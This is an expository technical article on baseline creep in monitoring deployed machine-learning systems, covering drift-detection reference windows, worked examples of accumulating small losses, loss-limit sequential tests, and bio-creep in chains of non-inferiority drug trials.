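# Re-baselining and baseline creep in the monitoring of AI systems

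## What a baseline is and how it comes to move

A *baseline*, or reference, is the data, system version or measured behaviour with which a monitor compares the present AI system. Organisations that run a fraud classifier, a medical image reader or a chatbot usually keep monitoring it after release, because both the system and the data it receives can change. They might compare this month's inputs with last year's, or the new version's error rate with the old one's. Re-baselining means replacing the baseline. The *original baseline* is the one that assessors fixed when they first examined and accepted the system, and the *current baseline* is the one in use now, after any replacements.

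Suppose a team accepts a small change to a system, makes the changed system its new reference, and does the same with each later change. Every comparison can pass while the system moves steadily away from the behaviour originally assessed. *Baseline creep* is the growth of that distance.

### What a drift monitor does

*Drift* is change over time in the data a system receives or in how the system behaves. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023), a survey of drift detection methods, divides detection into four steps. The monitor first collects data, usually a *reference window* (the past data that serves as the baseline) and a window of recent data. It then summarises each window, for instance by sorting the values into bins and counting them. Next, it computes a distance between the two summaries. Last, it converts that distance to a common scale,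 such as the p-value of a statistical test, so that it can use a threshold to determine whether to raise an alarm.

If 20% of a lender's applicants were under 30 in the reference window and 35% are under 30 this month, the distance is large and the alarm probably sounds. The lender could not have detected the change from the 35% alone. Hinder and colleagues define drift as a difference between the distributions that generate the data at two points in time, so a monitor needs data from more than one time to detect it. Even methods that use a single window test whether the data in it depend on when they arrived.

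*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, treats the choice of baseline and the choice of threshold as separate decisions because the same computed number can lead to different conclusions under different baselines. A team can therefore make a monitor more lenient by replacing its baseline, without changing the threshold. The baseline's reference window may stay fixed until someone resets it, or it may grow, slide forward with time, or exist only implicitly in a model trained on past data.

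### The shapes of drift

Researchers sort drift by how it unfolds:

- In *abrupt* drift the old distribution gives way to a new one at a single moment, as consumer behaviour did when COVID-19 arrived.
- In *incremental* drift the distribution changes through a run of small intermediate states, as a slowly shifting climate changes harvests.
- In *gradual* drift old and new distributions both supply data for a while, with the new one becoming more common.
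- In *recurring* drift an earlier distribution comes back, as holiday spending does each year.

The examples come from Khan and Sadaoui's *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026). The line between gradual and incremental drift is less clear than the list suggests. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) notes a debate over whether the two differ, and argues that one process can be both. In its example, as card holders receive cards with radio chips, new kinds of fraud become more common until everyone has the new card.

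Incremental drift matters most for baseline creep. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) describes it as change in which neighbouring states differ so little that an observer notices the drift only over a longer period. A monitor that always uses a recent reference never compares states that far apart, so it can miss the change.

Drift is *virtual* when only the inputs change, and *real* when the link between inputs and outcomes changes. A weather model trained in autumn receives unfamiliar inputs in winter, but those inputs relate to the weather in the same way, so the drift is virtual. Real drift occurs when a new strain of an illness appears and the same symptoms point to a different diagnosis. A reference made only of inputs can miss this change entirely, since the patients may look just as they did before.

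### Three things a team can re-baseline

**Reference data.** *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes a monitoring service in which the operator specifies a baseline dataset (a file of validation data in the sample code), and a job processes it before scheduled monitoring begins. Someone has to change this baseline deliberately. Other monitors update theirs routinely. *MOSS* (2026) describes a monitor for search and recommendation systems that runs every four hours and compares each run with a weighted baseline from the last seven days. It also compares those seven days with a 30-day baseline. Both windows advance with the calendar, so the reference data changes continually without anyone deciding to change it.

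**The reference version of the system.** Developers can compare a new candidate with the *incumbent*, the version then in use, or with an older version they have kept. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that a stored version must still run. If the old release now fails too, on today's infrastructure, the comparison no longer has a fixed reference, and the paper recommends holding the new release until someone understands why.

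*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study in which successive language models judged the same research papers, shows how much can depend on the version chosen as the baseline. Under one set of instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 95% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. Changing the prompt or the client software moved any one model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points. The Opus comparison used only about two dozen papers, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance. An editor who adopted Opus 5.5 as the new baseline would consider an acceptance rate of one paper in five normal.

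The **acceptance criterion** is the measure, test conditions and limit that a version must satisfy. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) give a typical one in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. An updated diagnostic model is acceptable if it improves on the comparator in at least one respect, such as sensitivity, and loses no more than a fixed amount in any other. That amount is the *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss that still counts as "no worse".

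A developer can rewrite the margin openly. The criterion can also move when the tests or the scorer change, even if nobody edits the document that records it. *Who Drifted* (2026) examines the case where a language model grades another system's outputs. The grader is itself a service, and an unannounced update to it can look like a decline in the system under test.

It helps to distinguish the test data, the allowed margin and the system used for comparison, because changing one doesn't change the others. A company that compares each release only with the previous one is no longer measuring change from its original system, even if it keeps its original test data and one-point margin.

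### Why baselines have to move

The most obvious reason a baseline moves is that the world changes. Khan and Sadaoui list fraudsters who invent new tactics, buyers who adopt mobile wallets and machines that wear with age; models trained on the old patterns become obsolete and produce false alarms. A monitor that still used 2019 shopping data as its baseline would have raised alarms through much of the pandemic, and people stop reading constant alarms. Recurring drift is a partial exception. If a retailer's December figures differ from October's, the retailer may do better to compare them with last December's than to adopt a new baseline that will be wrong by February.

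Developers also change systems on purpose. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic for language-model systems, the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose a different kind of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr[\,g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\,]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the outcome that version $t$ chooses for request $x$. A value above zero is not in itself a failure, as *RADE* points out, because the update may have improved those outcomes. If it did, the old behaviour is the wrong reference for the next comparison.

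Consecutive values are not enough to determine the total distance, however. Ten updates that each alter 2% of outcomes could leave 20% of them different from the original if each update affects different requests, or none if later updates undo earlier ones. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the last version directly with the first.

The first version of a system may also have been poor. Feng and colleagues consider two simple approval policies. "Baseline" compares every proposed update with the first approved model, which suits a system that was accurate from the start. "Reset" compares each update with the most recently approved model, which encourages improvement.

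A permanent baseline protects only the level of performance measured in the first assessment, not any later gains. For example, if a classifier began at 80% accuracy and has since reached 92%, a rule that lets accuracy fall at most one point below the original baseline would allow a single update to reduce it to 79%.

The party that moves a baseline may do so for its own benefit. Feng and colleagues note that makers of medical products have modified their products to extend patents and to hinder competitors, who struggle to compare themselves with a benchmark that keeps changing.

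### What goes when the old baseline goes

The evidence that justified the system's release, such as a clinical trial or a fairness audit, was about the original version. Once a newer baseline replaces the original, a pass means that the system is close to the last accepted version. How far that pass supports relying on the original evidence depends on every comparison in between.

Sometimes the people who rely on the evidence do not control the change. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examines audits of language models that an outside provider serves. The provider may keep the model but change how it serves it, or may replace the model and redirect requests to a successor. Neither change is reflected in the existing audit report.

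The same work cites a ride-sharing case in which a measure became outdated. Earlier research had documented discrimination when drivers decided whether to accept a request. After platforms changed what drivers see of a request, Mejia and Parker (2021) no longer found discrimination at that stage, but they did find it in cancellations after acceptance. A team that monitored only the request stage would have recorded an improvement and, if it re-baselined on that figure, made it the new standard for comparison.

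*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) addresses the trade-off for AI agents that modify their own prompts, memory and tools. Lonkar's scheme compares a candidate update with the current version on the objective it aims to improve, and with a fixed earlier reference on the abilities it must not damage. The fixed reference stops the standard for those abilities from slipping after each update. But cumulative drift can return if someone later replaces the reference without comparing the new one with the old. Lonkar acknowledges that the mathematics does not ensure that the first reference is a good one, and he has not tested the scheme on a working agent.

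### Ten small losses

A classifier starts at 92% accuracy. Its developers tolerate a loss of 1 percentage point, and each of ten successive updates lowers accuracy by 0.4 points. The table shows how the classifier's accuracy changes if every update is deployed, and the conclusion each comparison would support.

| Update | Accuracy | Loss against predecessor | Verdict | Loss against original | Verdict |
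|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 0.4 | pass | 0.4 | pass |
| 2 | 91.2% | 0.4 | pass | 0.8 | pass |
| 3 | 90.8% | 0.4 | pass | 1.2 | fail |
| 4 | 90.4% | 0.4 | pass | 1.6 | fail |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 88.0% | 0.4 | pass | 4.0 | fail |

If each update is compared with its predecessor, every update passes and the system ends at 88% accuracy, making 1,200 mistakes on 10,000 cases instead of the original 800. The third update fails if updates are compared with the original system. The developers would then keep the second version, at 91.2%, and reject any later candidate below 91%.

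If the limit is $m$ points and each update is compared with the one before, $n$ updates can lose up to $n \times m$ points. In this example that is ten points, which would take the classifier to 82%. If each update is compared with the original instead, the total loss can't exceed $m$ points, however many updates follow. Statisticians who study drug approvals call the same effect bio-creep.

A fixed reference offers less protection if the developers reset it often. If they compare each update with a stored version but replace that version after every second accepted update, the losses they see are 0.4 points, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. None exceeds 1 point, so all ten updates pass and the classifier again ends at 88%. If they waited for three updates before each reset, the third would fail because the loss would reach 1.2 points.

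The example leaves out the sampling error in each accuracy estimate. On a test set of 1,000 cases, an accuracy near 92% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, more than twice the loss at each step, so a real team might not detect any single decline.

### The kinds of evidence

Theory can prove what a given rule permits, as the multiplication above does, but only under its own assumptions. Simulations add random variation and can show how often creep appears in an artificial setting. Feng and colleagues, for example, mostly hold the patient population constant in their simulations. Experiments on drift detectors or human judges can isolate a cause, though under simpler conditions than in a working organisation.

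Case studies describe how people come to accept one small departure after another. Researchers usually choose cases where something went wrong, so the studies are a poor guide to how often creep does harm. Public records from outside AI show that an institution changed its reference and what reasons it gave. Product documentation describes what monitoring software does by default. Written rules show what regulators or developers require, but not whether anyone complies.

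Evidence from systems in live use is scarce. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluate monitoring in live production.

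## Theory of reference windows: what fixed, growing, sliding and adaptive references can detect

A drift detector compares two samples of data and can find only the differences between them. When change is slow, those differences depend on how far apart in time the samples are, which depends on the type of reference window. Hinder and colleagues distinguish four types. A *fixed* window stays the same until it is reset. A *growing* window keeps its starting point and adds each new observation, while a *sliding* window keeps its length and drops the oldest observations as new ones arrive. With an *implicit* window, the detector measures the difference by a trained model's error on new data.

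Calikus, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2019), in *No Free Lunch But A Cheaper Supper*, a framework for finding anomalies in data streams, also list *damped* windows, which give older observations less and less weight, and *adaptive* windows, whose length depends on the data. They write the updating of a reference as

$$R_t = L(x_t, R_{t-1})$$

where $R_t$ is the reference after observation $x_t$ and $L$ is the updating rule. Each reference comes from the one before it and one new observation. A rule that returns $R_{t-1}$ unchanged gives a fixed reference. Under other rules the original data survive only as far as $L$ happens to keep them, and nothing in the formula measures how far $R_t$ has moved from the first reference.

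An implicit reference may be fixed or moving. *Suitability of Different Metric Choices for Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2022) describes a simple moving case, in which the detector compares the stored mean of past data with the mean of a recent window. When an observation drops out of the recent window, the detector adds it to the stored mean, so drifted data eventually become part of the reference. The paper also describes a separate weakness of implicit references, which is that a detector that relies on the model's error will miss changes in the data that don't affect that error.

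Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, proposed ADWIN, an adaptive window, so that users don't have to guess in advance how fast their data will change. ADWIN keeps one window of recent data, which grows while the data are stable. It tries splitting the window at successive points into an older part, which serves as the reference, and a newer part, and finds the split where the two differ most. If that difference is too large to be explained by chance, ADWIN shortens the window by dropping old data.

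### A fixed baseline with an automatic reset

Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004), in *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, combine a fixed reference with a reset after every detection. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Take the first $m_1$ observations as the baseline window and the next $m_2$ as the current window.
2. When a new observation arrives, slide the current window forward by one and leave the baseline where it is.
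3. Compute the distance between the two windows.
4. If the distance exceeds a threshold $\alpha$, report a change, clear the windows and return to step 1 with the data that follow.

Kifer and colleagues stress that the baseline must stay fixed in step 2, because otherwise the detector would lose its reference to the original distribution. By "original" they mean the distribution since the last detected change. The detector discards its first baseline at the first alarm.

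The full procedure runs several pairs of windows in parallel, each with its own sizes and threshold. Small windows detect sudden, large changes, and large windows detect smaller changes that last longer. But an alarm from any pair clears the windows in every pair. If a brief fault triggers an alarm in the small windows, the large windows also lose their baseline and the evidence of any slow drift they were close to detecting.

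The distance in step 3 is twice the largest difference between the two windows in the probability of any set in a family the user chooses. The lender's share of applicants under 30 rose from 20% to 35%, so if the family includes "under 30", the distance is at least 0.30. Restricting the family keeps the detector from reacting to trivial differences. Kifer and colleagues note that, on an unrestricted measure, two distributions can differ substantially merely because they differ in how often a number's ninth decimal digit is 5.

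Their definition of change suits sudden drift better than slow drift. They define a change as two consecutive observations coming from different distributions, and they require the detector to catch it only if those distributions differ by more than some threshold. During slow drift, consecutive distributions may never differ by that much. The fixed baseline can still reveal the drift, since the detector compares today's data with the baseline and not with yesterday's.

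There are two practical reasons for the reset. A data stream is too long to store in full, and a model built on data from before a change will be inaccurate after it. Neither implies that the new state is acceptable. The first baseline is only $m_1$ observations, so it can be kept even when memory is limited.

### What steady drift does to each reference

Suppose a classifier's error rate starts at 8% and rises by $r = 0.02$ percentage points every day. Its operators want an alarm when the measured gap reaches $T = 1$ point. This example ignores sampling error for now.

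With a fixed reference from day 0, the gap after $t$ days is $rt$. It reaches $T$ after $T/r$ days, which is day 50.

A growing reference averages everything since day 0, so by day $t$ its mean has risen by $rt/2$. The gap between today's error rate and that mean is also $rt/2$, so the alarm comes after $2T/r$ days. That is day 100, when the error rate has already risen by 2 points. The stored mean in the 2022 example gives the same result. If you split a period of steady drift in two, the centres of the parts are half the period apart wherever the split falls.

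Two adjacent sliding windows of $w$ days have centres $w$ days apart, so their means differ by $rw$. With $w = 30$, the gap is 0.6 points on day 60 and still 0.6 points on day 600, so the alarm never fires.

An exponentially weighted baseline, a common form of damped window, moves a fraction $a$ of the way towards each new value:

$$b_t = (1-a)\,b_{t-1} + a\,x_t$$

Let $e_t = x_t - b_{t-1}$ be the gap between today's value and yesterday's baseline. Each day the baseline closes a fraction $a$ of the gap and the drift adds $r$, so $e_{t+1} = (1-a)\,e_t + r$. The gap levels off at $r/a$. If $a = 0.05$, that is 0.4 points, and the alarm never fires. For the alarm to fire, $a$ must be below $r/T$, here 0.02. With $a = 0.01$, the gap rises towards 2 points and passes the threshold of 1 point on day 69.

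| Reference | Gap after $t$ days | First alarm | Gap after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at day 0 | $rt$ | day 50 | 7.3 points |
| Growing since day 0 | $rt/2$ | day 100 | 3.65 points |
| Adjacent sliding windows, 30 days each | $rw$ | never | 0.6 points |
| Exponentially weighted, $a = 0.05$ | approaches $r/a$ | never | 0.4 points |

After a year the error rate has risen 7.3 points, from 8% to 15.3%, but the sliding monitor still shows a difference of 0.6 points, as it did in the second month. This is baseline creep, and it can happen without anyone deciding to accept a worse system.

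In every row, the gap is the rate of drift multiplied by the time between the centre of the reference and the centre of the current data. Operators can therefore calculate in advance what drift a moving reference will miss. With a one-point threshold, adjacent 30-day windows never detect steady drift slower than a thirtieth of a point a day, or about 12 points a year.

### What each reset gives away

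The fixed reference does best in the table, but only until its first alarm. If the operators reset it on day 50 and carry on, the next alarm comes on day 100 and others follow every 50 days, making seven in a year. On the last day of the year, the monitor shows a gap of 0.3 points. After $k$ resets, the error rate can be up to $(k+1)T$ above its starting point before another alarm sounds.

Resetting a growing reference adds more drift to the baseline each time, because the error rate has risen by $2T$ when the alarm sounds and the new reference includes the whole rise. For the same 7.3-point rise over the year, the operators would get three alarms, on days 100, 200 and 300.

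Real windows also take time to fill. In the scheme of Kifer and colleagues, suppose the baseline and the current window each hold 30 days of data. The baseline is centred on day 15, and the current window is always centred 15 days in the past, so the gap between their average error rates reaches 1 point on day 80 instead of day 50. By then the error rate has risen by 1.6 points. A new baseline then begins to fill, and the next alarm comes 80 days later. Having four alarms in a year can make the system seem fairly healthy, perhaps healthier than if it had seven, although the error rate rises equally fast in both cases.

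Resetting the baseline after an alarm is reasonable if retraining has restored the model's performance. In the general procedure that Khan and Sadaoui describe for detectors that track a model's performance, an alarm leads to retraining on recent data, and the detector then empties its buffer. If retraining brings the error rate back to 8%, the new baseline hides no loss. But an automatic procedure also resets when the model hasn't been repaired or has recovered only partly, and the new baseline then hides the remaining loss.

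### Sampling error

The "never" in the table assumes exact measurements and a threshold on the size of the gap. With 1,000 labelled cases a day and no drift, an operator who compared single days with a known baseline of 8% would still see a rise of more than one percentage point on roughly one day in eight. Averaging over more days reduces this noise, and the difference between two 30-day windows has a standard error of about 0.22 percentage points.

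At that precision, the 0.6-point gap between adjacent sliding windows is 2.7 standard errors, and a significance test would often detect it. A sliding reference can therefore reveal slow drift if there is enough data and operators base the threshold on statistical significance. Even with the one-point threshold, noise would push the measured gap above one point about 4% of the time. With 50 cases a day, the standard error of the difference is about 1 point, and a significance test would usually miss the 0.6-point gap.

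More sensitive tests raise more false alarms, and repeated testing adds to them. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated a stream in which nothing changed and tested it using a standard confidence bound with a nominal error rate of 10%. When they checked the bound once, at a sample size fixed in advance, roughly 10% of runs gave a false alarm. When they recalculated it as data arrived, up to 1,000 observations, the share of runs with at least one false alarm soon exceeded 10%. Dividing the 10% among the repeated checks restores the guarantee but makes real changes harder to detect.

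Hinder and colleagues argue that any detector will miss some drift, because detecting ever smaller changes requires ever more data. They therefore give priority to controlling false alarms, and add that missing very mild drift usually matters less. This is reasonable for a single comparison, but a poor guide when mild drift continues and the reference moves with it, because the harm then comes from the accumulated drift.

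Adaptive windows deal with part of this problem, because they can lengthen until a slow drift becomes visible. A threshold for this kind of detector can come from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value. If the older part of the window holds $n_0$ observations between 0 and 1, the newer part holds $n_1$, and nothing has changed, their means differ by more than

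$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/p)}{2m}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1}$$

with probability at most $p$. The threshold is lowest for an even division. Under steady drift, a window of $n$ days has a gap of $rn/2$ between its parts. With $k$ cases a day, the expected gap reaches the threshold when

$$n = \left(\frac{8\ln(2/p)}{k\,r^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

If $p$ is 1 in 10,000 and the drift, as a proportion, is $r = 0.0002$ a day, then with 1,000 cases a day the window grows to about 126 days before the detector cuts it, by which time the error rate has risen by 2.5 points. With 50 cases a day, the cut comes after about 341 days, when the error rate has risen by 6.8 points. Drift eight times slower takes only four times as long to produce a cut.

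An adaptive window can detect drift that short sliding windows miss, but when it does, it cuts its oldest data. It then spans only as much drift as it takes to trigger another cut, so the total drift since day 0 is lost unless someone stored the first data separately or recorded the cuts.

### The case for a moving reference

The clearest argument against a fixed reference is that it can raise alarms on normal calendar effects. Suppose a shop's return rate rises and falls over the year, reaching 3 percentage points either side of its average. A monitor with a one-point threshold and a reference fixed at the yearly average would raise an alarm on about 286 days each year, even though nothing was wrong. A sliding monitor that compared adjacent 14-day windows would raise no alarms at the same threshold, because the windows would never differ by more than about 0.7 points.

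Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier cancels the seasonal swing and still shows a steady drift of 0.02 points a day as a gap of 7.3 points. The shop needs a year of history before it can do this. The reference also moves, so a drift of just under 1 point a year would pass every comparison.

Averaging over whole seasons can also remove the swing. However, Hinder and colleagues warn that dividing the data unsuitably can hide drift, because each window contributes only its average over time. A rise and fall within one window barely changes its mean. They also cite theoretical work suggesting that this is seldom a problem in practice.

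Calikus and colleagues want the reference updated continuously to represent what is normal now. This is surely right for an anomaly detector that looks for the odd sensor reading among thousands, but the approach depends on recent data being mostly healthy. If a machine wears out over two years, its recent readings are typical of a worn machine, and a reference that follows them will count wear as normal.

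Whether to move the reference depends on whether the change is acceptable, and the distance between two sets of inputs doesn't measure that. For example, a lender might attract younger applicants and still predict defaults as accurately as before.

### Testing against a limit on loss

Podkopaev and Ramdas respond by changing the hypothesis. Instead of comparing distributions, they test whether the model's expected loss, for instance its error rate, has risen by more than an amount fixed in advance:

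$$H_0:\; R_T \le R_S + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

Here $R_S$ is the expected loss on the *source* data (the kind developers used to train and assess the model), $R_T$ is the expected loss on the data the model now receives, and $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the tolerance. A shift counts as benign if the loss stays within the limit, however different the inputs look.

To run the test, the developers first measure the model's loss on held-out source data and compute an upper confidence bound on the true source loss, which may be higher than the measured loss. After release, the monitor updates a lower confidence bound on the current loss as correct answers become available. It raises an alarm when this lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. The lower bound comes from a type of confidence interval that holds at all times simultaneously, so operators can check it after every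 case and still keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, such as 5%.

Uncertainty about the baseline adds to the tolerance. In one simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 source cases and a tolerance of 5 points. The upper bound on source error was about 2.5 points above the measured value, so the lower bound on present error had to exceed that value by about 7.5 points to trigger an alarm. A developer who assesses a system on a small sample therefore leaves more room for later decline to go undetected.

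In a test with distorted images of handwritten digits, only shifting the digits consistently degraded the network's performance enough to count as harmful, although this is arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye. A monitor that ranked the distortions by how different the images looked might well have ordered them differently than a ranking by harm to performance.

When the data keep changing, there is no single present loss to estimate, so Podkopaev and Ramdas test the average loss since deployment. Under steady drift that average rises by $rt/2$, and with exact measurements it passes a one-point tolerance on day 100, just as with a growing reference. Here the baseline is fixed, and the delay arises because the current average includes the lower losses from earlier days. Those earlier losses also delay the detection of sudden failures. If a model works well for 365 days and its error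 rate then jumps by 5 points, the average since deployment takes another 92 days to rise by more than 1 point.

The proposed remedy is to start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. Recent tests contain no old successes, and all the tests can keep the same fixed limit. However, this method no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and guarantees only a minimum average time before one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related method to the same task and finds that the expected delay is shorter when the increase in loss is larger. The analysis assumes one sudden change. Slow drift begins with an increase close to zero, so its early stages are the hardest to detect with any of these methods.

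The more recent *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also uses a fixed reference, the expected loss under nominal conditions, in which the model is known to perform well. It tests whether average loss since deployment has risen too far above that reference.

These tests have two practical drawbacks. First, they need correct answers for at least some cases. A lender may wait a year to learn who defaulted, on top of the delays above. Second, the limit depends on $R_S$, so it rises if developers retrain the model, accept a higher error rate and measure $R_S$ again. An absolute limit, such as 80% accuracy, would stay the same after retraining, and Podkopaev and Ramdas note that their method works equally well with one.

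### Adapting to mild shifts

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) lets the reference adapt to some changes and tests for the rest. Its example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from patients' records. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, who are well represented in the training data, no alarm is needed. If its patients become much older than those in the training data, or a new microbe makes children severely ill, the monitor should raise an alarm quickly.

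The method starts from a set of calibration cases with known outcomes. For each new case it computes the model's error and then the share of errors that are at least as large, which serves as a p-value. If nothing has changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor in effect bets against that. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each case by

$$1 + \epsilon\,(p - 0.5)$$

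where $\epsilon$ is $-1$, 0 or 1. A bet on small p-values ($\epsilon = -1$) multiplies the stake by 1.4 if $p$ turns out to be 0.1, and by 0.6 if it is 0.9. With evenly spread p-values no betting strategy gains on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. An alarm at 100 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

On its own, this would still test whether new data match the past, and could raise alarms about improvements. In an experiment with medical spending data, the unadapted version raised alarms after a shift that had made the model's prediction intervals *more* likely to contain the right answer. WATCH therefore runs a second monitor on the inputs alone. When that monitor detects a shift, WATCH starts reweighting the calibration cases to resemble the present inputs. For example, if young adults have become twice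 as common, calibration cases from young adults count for about twice as much relative to the others. The main alarm then sounds if reweighting can't account for the new data, either because the inputs lie too far outside the old ones or because the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

The main guarantee rests on a theorem that Prinster and colleagues corrected. Earlier versions omitted a condition on how new data may depend on the order of past data, and the current version includes a counterexample with three observations. The condition holds automatically for the hypothesis that WATCH tests in practice, so Prinster and colleagues consider the practical claims unaffected.

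In a comparison on three datasets, WATCH needed an average of 116 to 190 observations, depending on the dataset, to detect a harmful change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which is based on loss, needed 475 to 813 with a tolerance of zero. But the two methods test for different things, and WATCH sets no limit on loss. If a hospital's patients gradually become harder to diagnose but remain similar to some of the calibration cases, WATCH may adapt without a main alarm while the average error rate climbs. A test with a fixed limit on loss would eventually raise an alarm.

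Until adaptation begins, WATCH also adds new cases to the calibration set, so a slow change in outcomes can enter the reference, as it can with a growing window. Once adaptation begins, WATCH stops adding cases and changes only the weights.

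## Theory and simulation of repeated approvals: how small accepted losses add up

A sliding window replaces its baseline on a schedule, and in drug testing an approval can also replace the baseline. Once regulators approve a new treatment and doctors adopt it, companies may test the next treatment against that one instead of the older standard. If each treatment is slightly worse than its predecessor, a long enough series could end with an ineffective or harmful drug. *Current issues in non-inferiority trials* (Fleming, 2008) warns that repeated trials carry this risk, which is called bio-creep.

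### The non-inferiority trial

When researchers know that a drug saves lives, they usually can't ethically test a new one against a placebo, so they compare it with the existing drug, the *active comparator*. Doctors may accept a slightly smaller benefit if the new drug is easier to take or has milder side effects. A *non-inferiority trial* tests whether the loss of benefit is smaller than an agreed margin $m$.

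The researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two drugs. The new drug passes if the whole interval lies above $-m$. A drug that is truly worse by exactly $m$ has a 2.5% chance of passing.

If each approved drug becomes the comparator for the next, $K$ correct approvals can together lose almost $Km$, just as a series of small software updates can. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates this with four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard. The fourth trial compares only the third and fourth treatments.

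Few chains would come close to $Km$, because drugs that lose most of the margin seldom pass. Suppose a trial is large enough that a drug exactly as good as its comparator passes 90% of the time. A drug that is worse by half the margin then passes about 37% of the time. The chance of ten such drugs passing in a row is below 1 in 20,000. But a developer who can keep trying after failures needs only about 27 attempts, on average, to get ten passes. Few drug companies could afford 27 large trials of one treatment, but a software developer might propose 27 updates in a year.

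Regulators can also set the margin as a share of the comparator's benefit, for instance by requiring a new drug to keep at least half of it. The benefit then never reaches zero, but three successive approvals could reduce it to an eighth of the original.

### Simulated chains of trials

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of 11 trials to find out how often this happens. The first trial compared a drug with placebo, and the event it counted, such as death, occurred at 1.5 times the rate on placebo as on the drug. In the ten non-inferiority trials that followed, each new drug had to keep at least half of its comparator's effect. The comparator was normally the approved drug with the highest estimated benefit. Everson-Stewart and Emerson ran 1,000 chains for each combination of settings and counted those in which an "ineffective"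 drug (a placebo event rate no more than 1.10 times the drug's) or a harmful one (a placebo event rate lower than the drug's) won approval.

Bio-creep was rare as long as each drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial. In the worst setting, with trials that stopped after 100 events, 6.0% of chains approved an ineffective drug and 1.0% a harmful one. With 500 events per trial, those rates fell to 1.0% and 0.1%. In the setting that Everson-Stewart and Emerson examined most closely, the comparator's effect was about as likely to rise as to fall, and later approvals were no worse than earlier ones.

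One reason is that the simulation drew each new drug from the same fixed distribution, whatever the current standard was. A company that modifies an existing product doesn't start afresh each time. When Everson-Stewart and Emerson instead centred new drugs slightly below the current standard, the share of chains with an ineffective approval rose from zero to 23% in one setting. That version is closer to how developers update software, because each candidate is derived from the last. It also included a second problem, in that fewer patients could benefit from the drugs in each successive trial.

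This second problem concerns the *constancy assumption*, that a comparator works as well in the new trial as it did in the old one. A non-inferiority trial has no placebo group, so researchers have to estimate the comparator's benefit from earlier trials. According to Fleming's summary, the result can be relied on only if those estimates are relevant to the new setting. In the simulation, the share of patients who could respond to this class of drug fell from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last. Up to 16.3% of chains then led to the approval of an ineffective drug, and larger trials helped much less. With 500 events the worst rate was still 10.2%, because a bigger sample makes the comparison of the two drugs more precise but doesn't correct an outdated estimate of the older drug's benefit.

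Uncertainty also accumulates along the chain. The estimated benefit of the newest drug over placebo is the sum of all the estimated differences before it, so their variances add. With 100 events per trial, the standard error on the simulation's logarithmic scale is about 0.2 after the first trial and about 0.4 after three replacements, which is as large as the first drug's effect. A test that includes this uncertainty becomes harder to pass as the chain grows. When Everson-Stewart and Emerson also tried a test that ignored it, an ineffective drug was approved in 44% of chains under the least favourable assumptions.

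Errors in the first trial matter more than errors in later trials because every later estimate includes them. In one setting, chains that ended up approving an ineffective drug had begun with an average estimated effect of 0.66, compared with 0.55 in the other chains. The true effect was about 0.4. Even the other chains' average was too high, probably because a chain can begin only if its first trial succeeds, and trials that overestimate the effect by chance succeed more often.

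Everson-Stewart and Emerson got nearly the same results whether the comparator was the approved drug that looked best or the one that would give a useless candidate its best chance of passing. The conduct of a trial can matter more than the choice of comparator. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* notes that if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, because switching makes the two groups more alike.

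### Whether real trials have crept

D'Agostino and colleagues raised concerns about bio-creep in 2003. Members of the US Congress were worried enough to prompt a government study of how the drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), used non-inferiority trials. Gladstone and Vach recount this history in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (2014) and examine the margins of 174 real trials. For each real trial, they simulated 10,000 trials with the same margin and sample size and calculated how often a treatment that passed was truly worse than its comparator.

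The share of passing treatments that are worse than their comparators depends on how good the candidates are. In the scenario that Gladstone and Vach consider most important, 69% of the new treatments tested are worse, as are 52% of those that pass. If half of the candidates are worse, the share among those that pass is 36%. Margins were stricter in some fields than others. Under the 69% assumption, a treatment that passed had a 40% chance of being worse in the median cancer trial and a 63% chance in the median psychiatry or diabetes trial.

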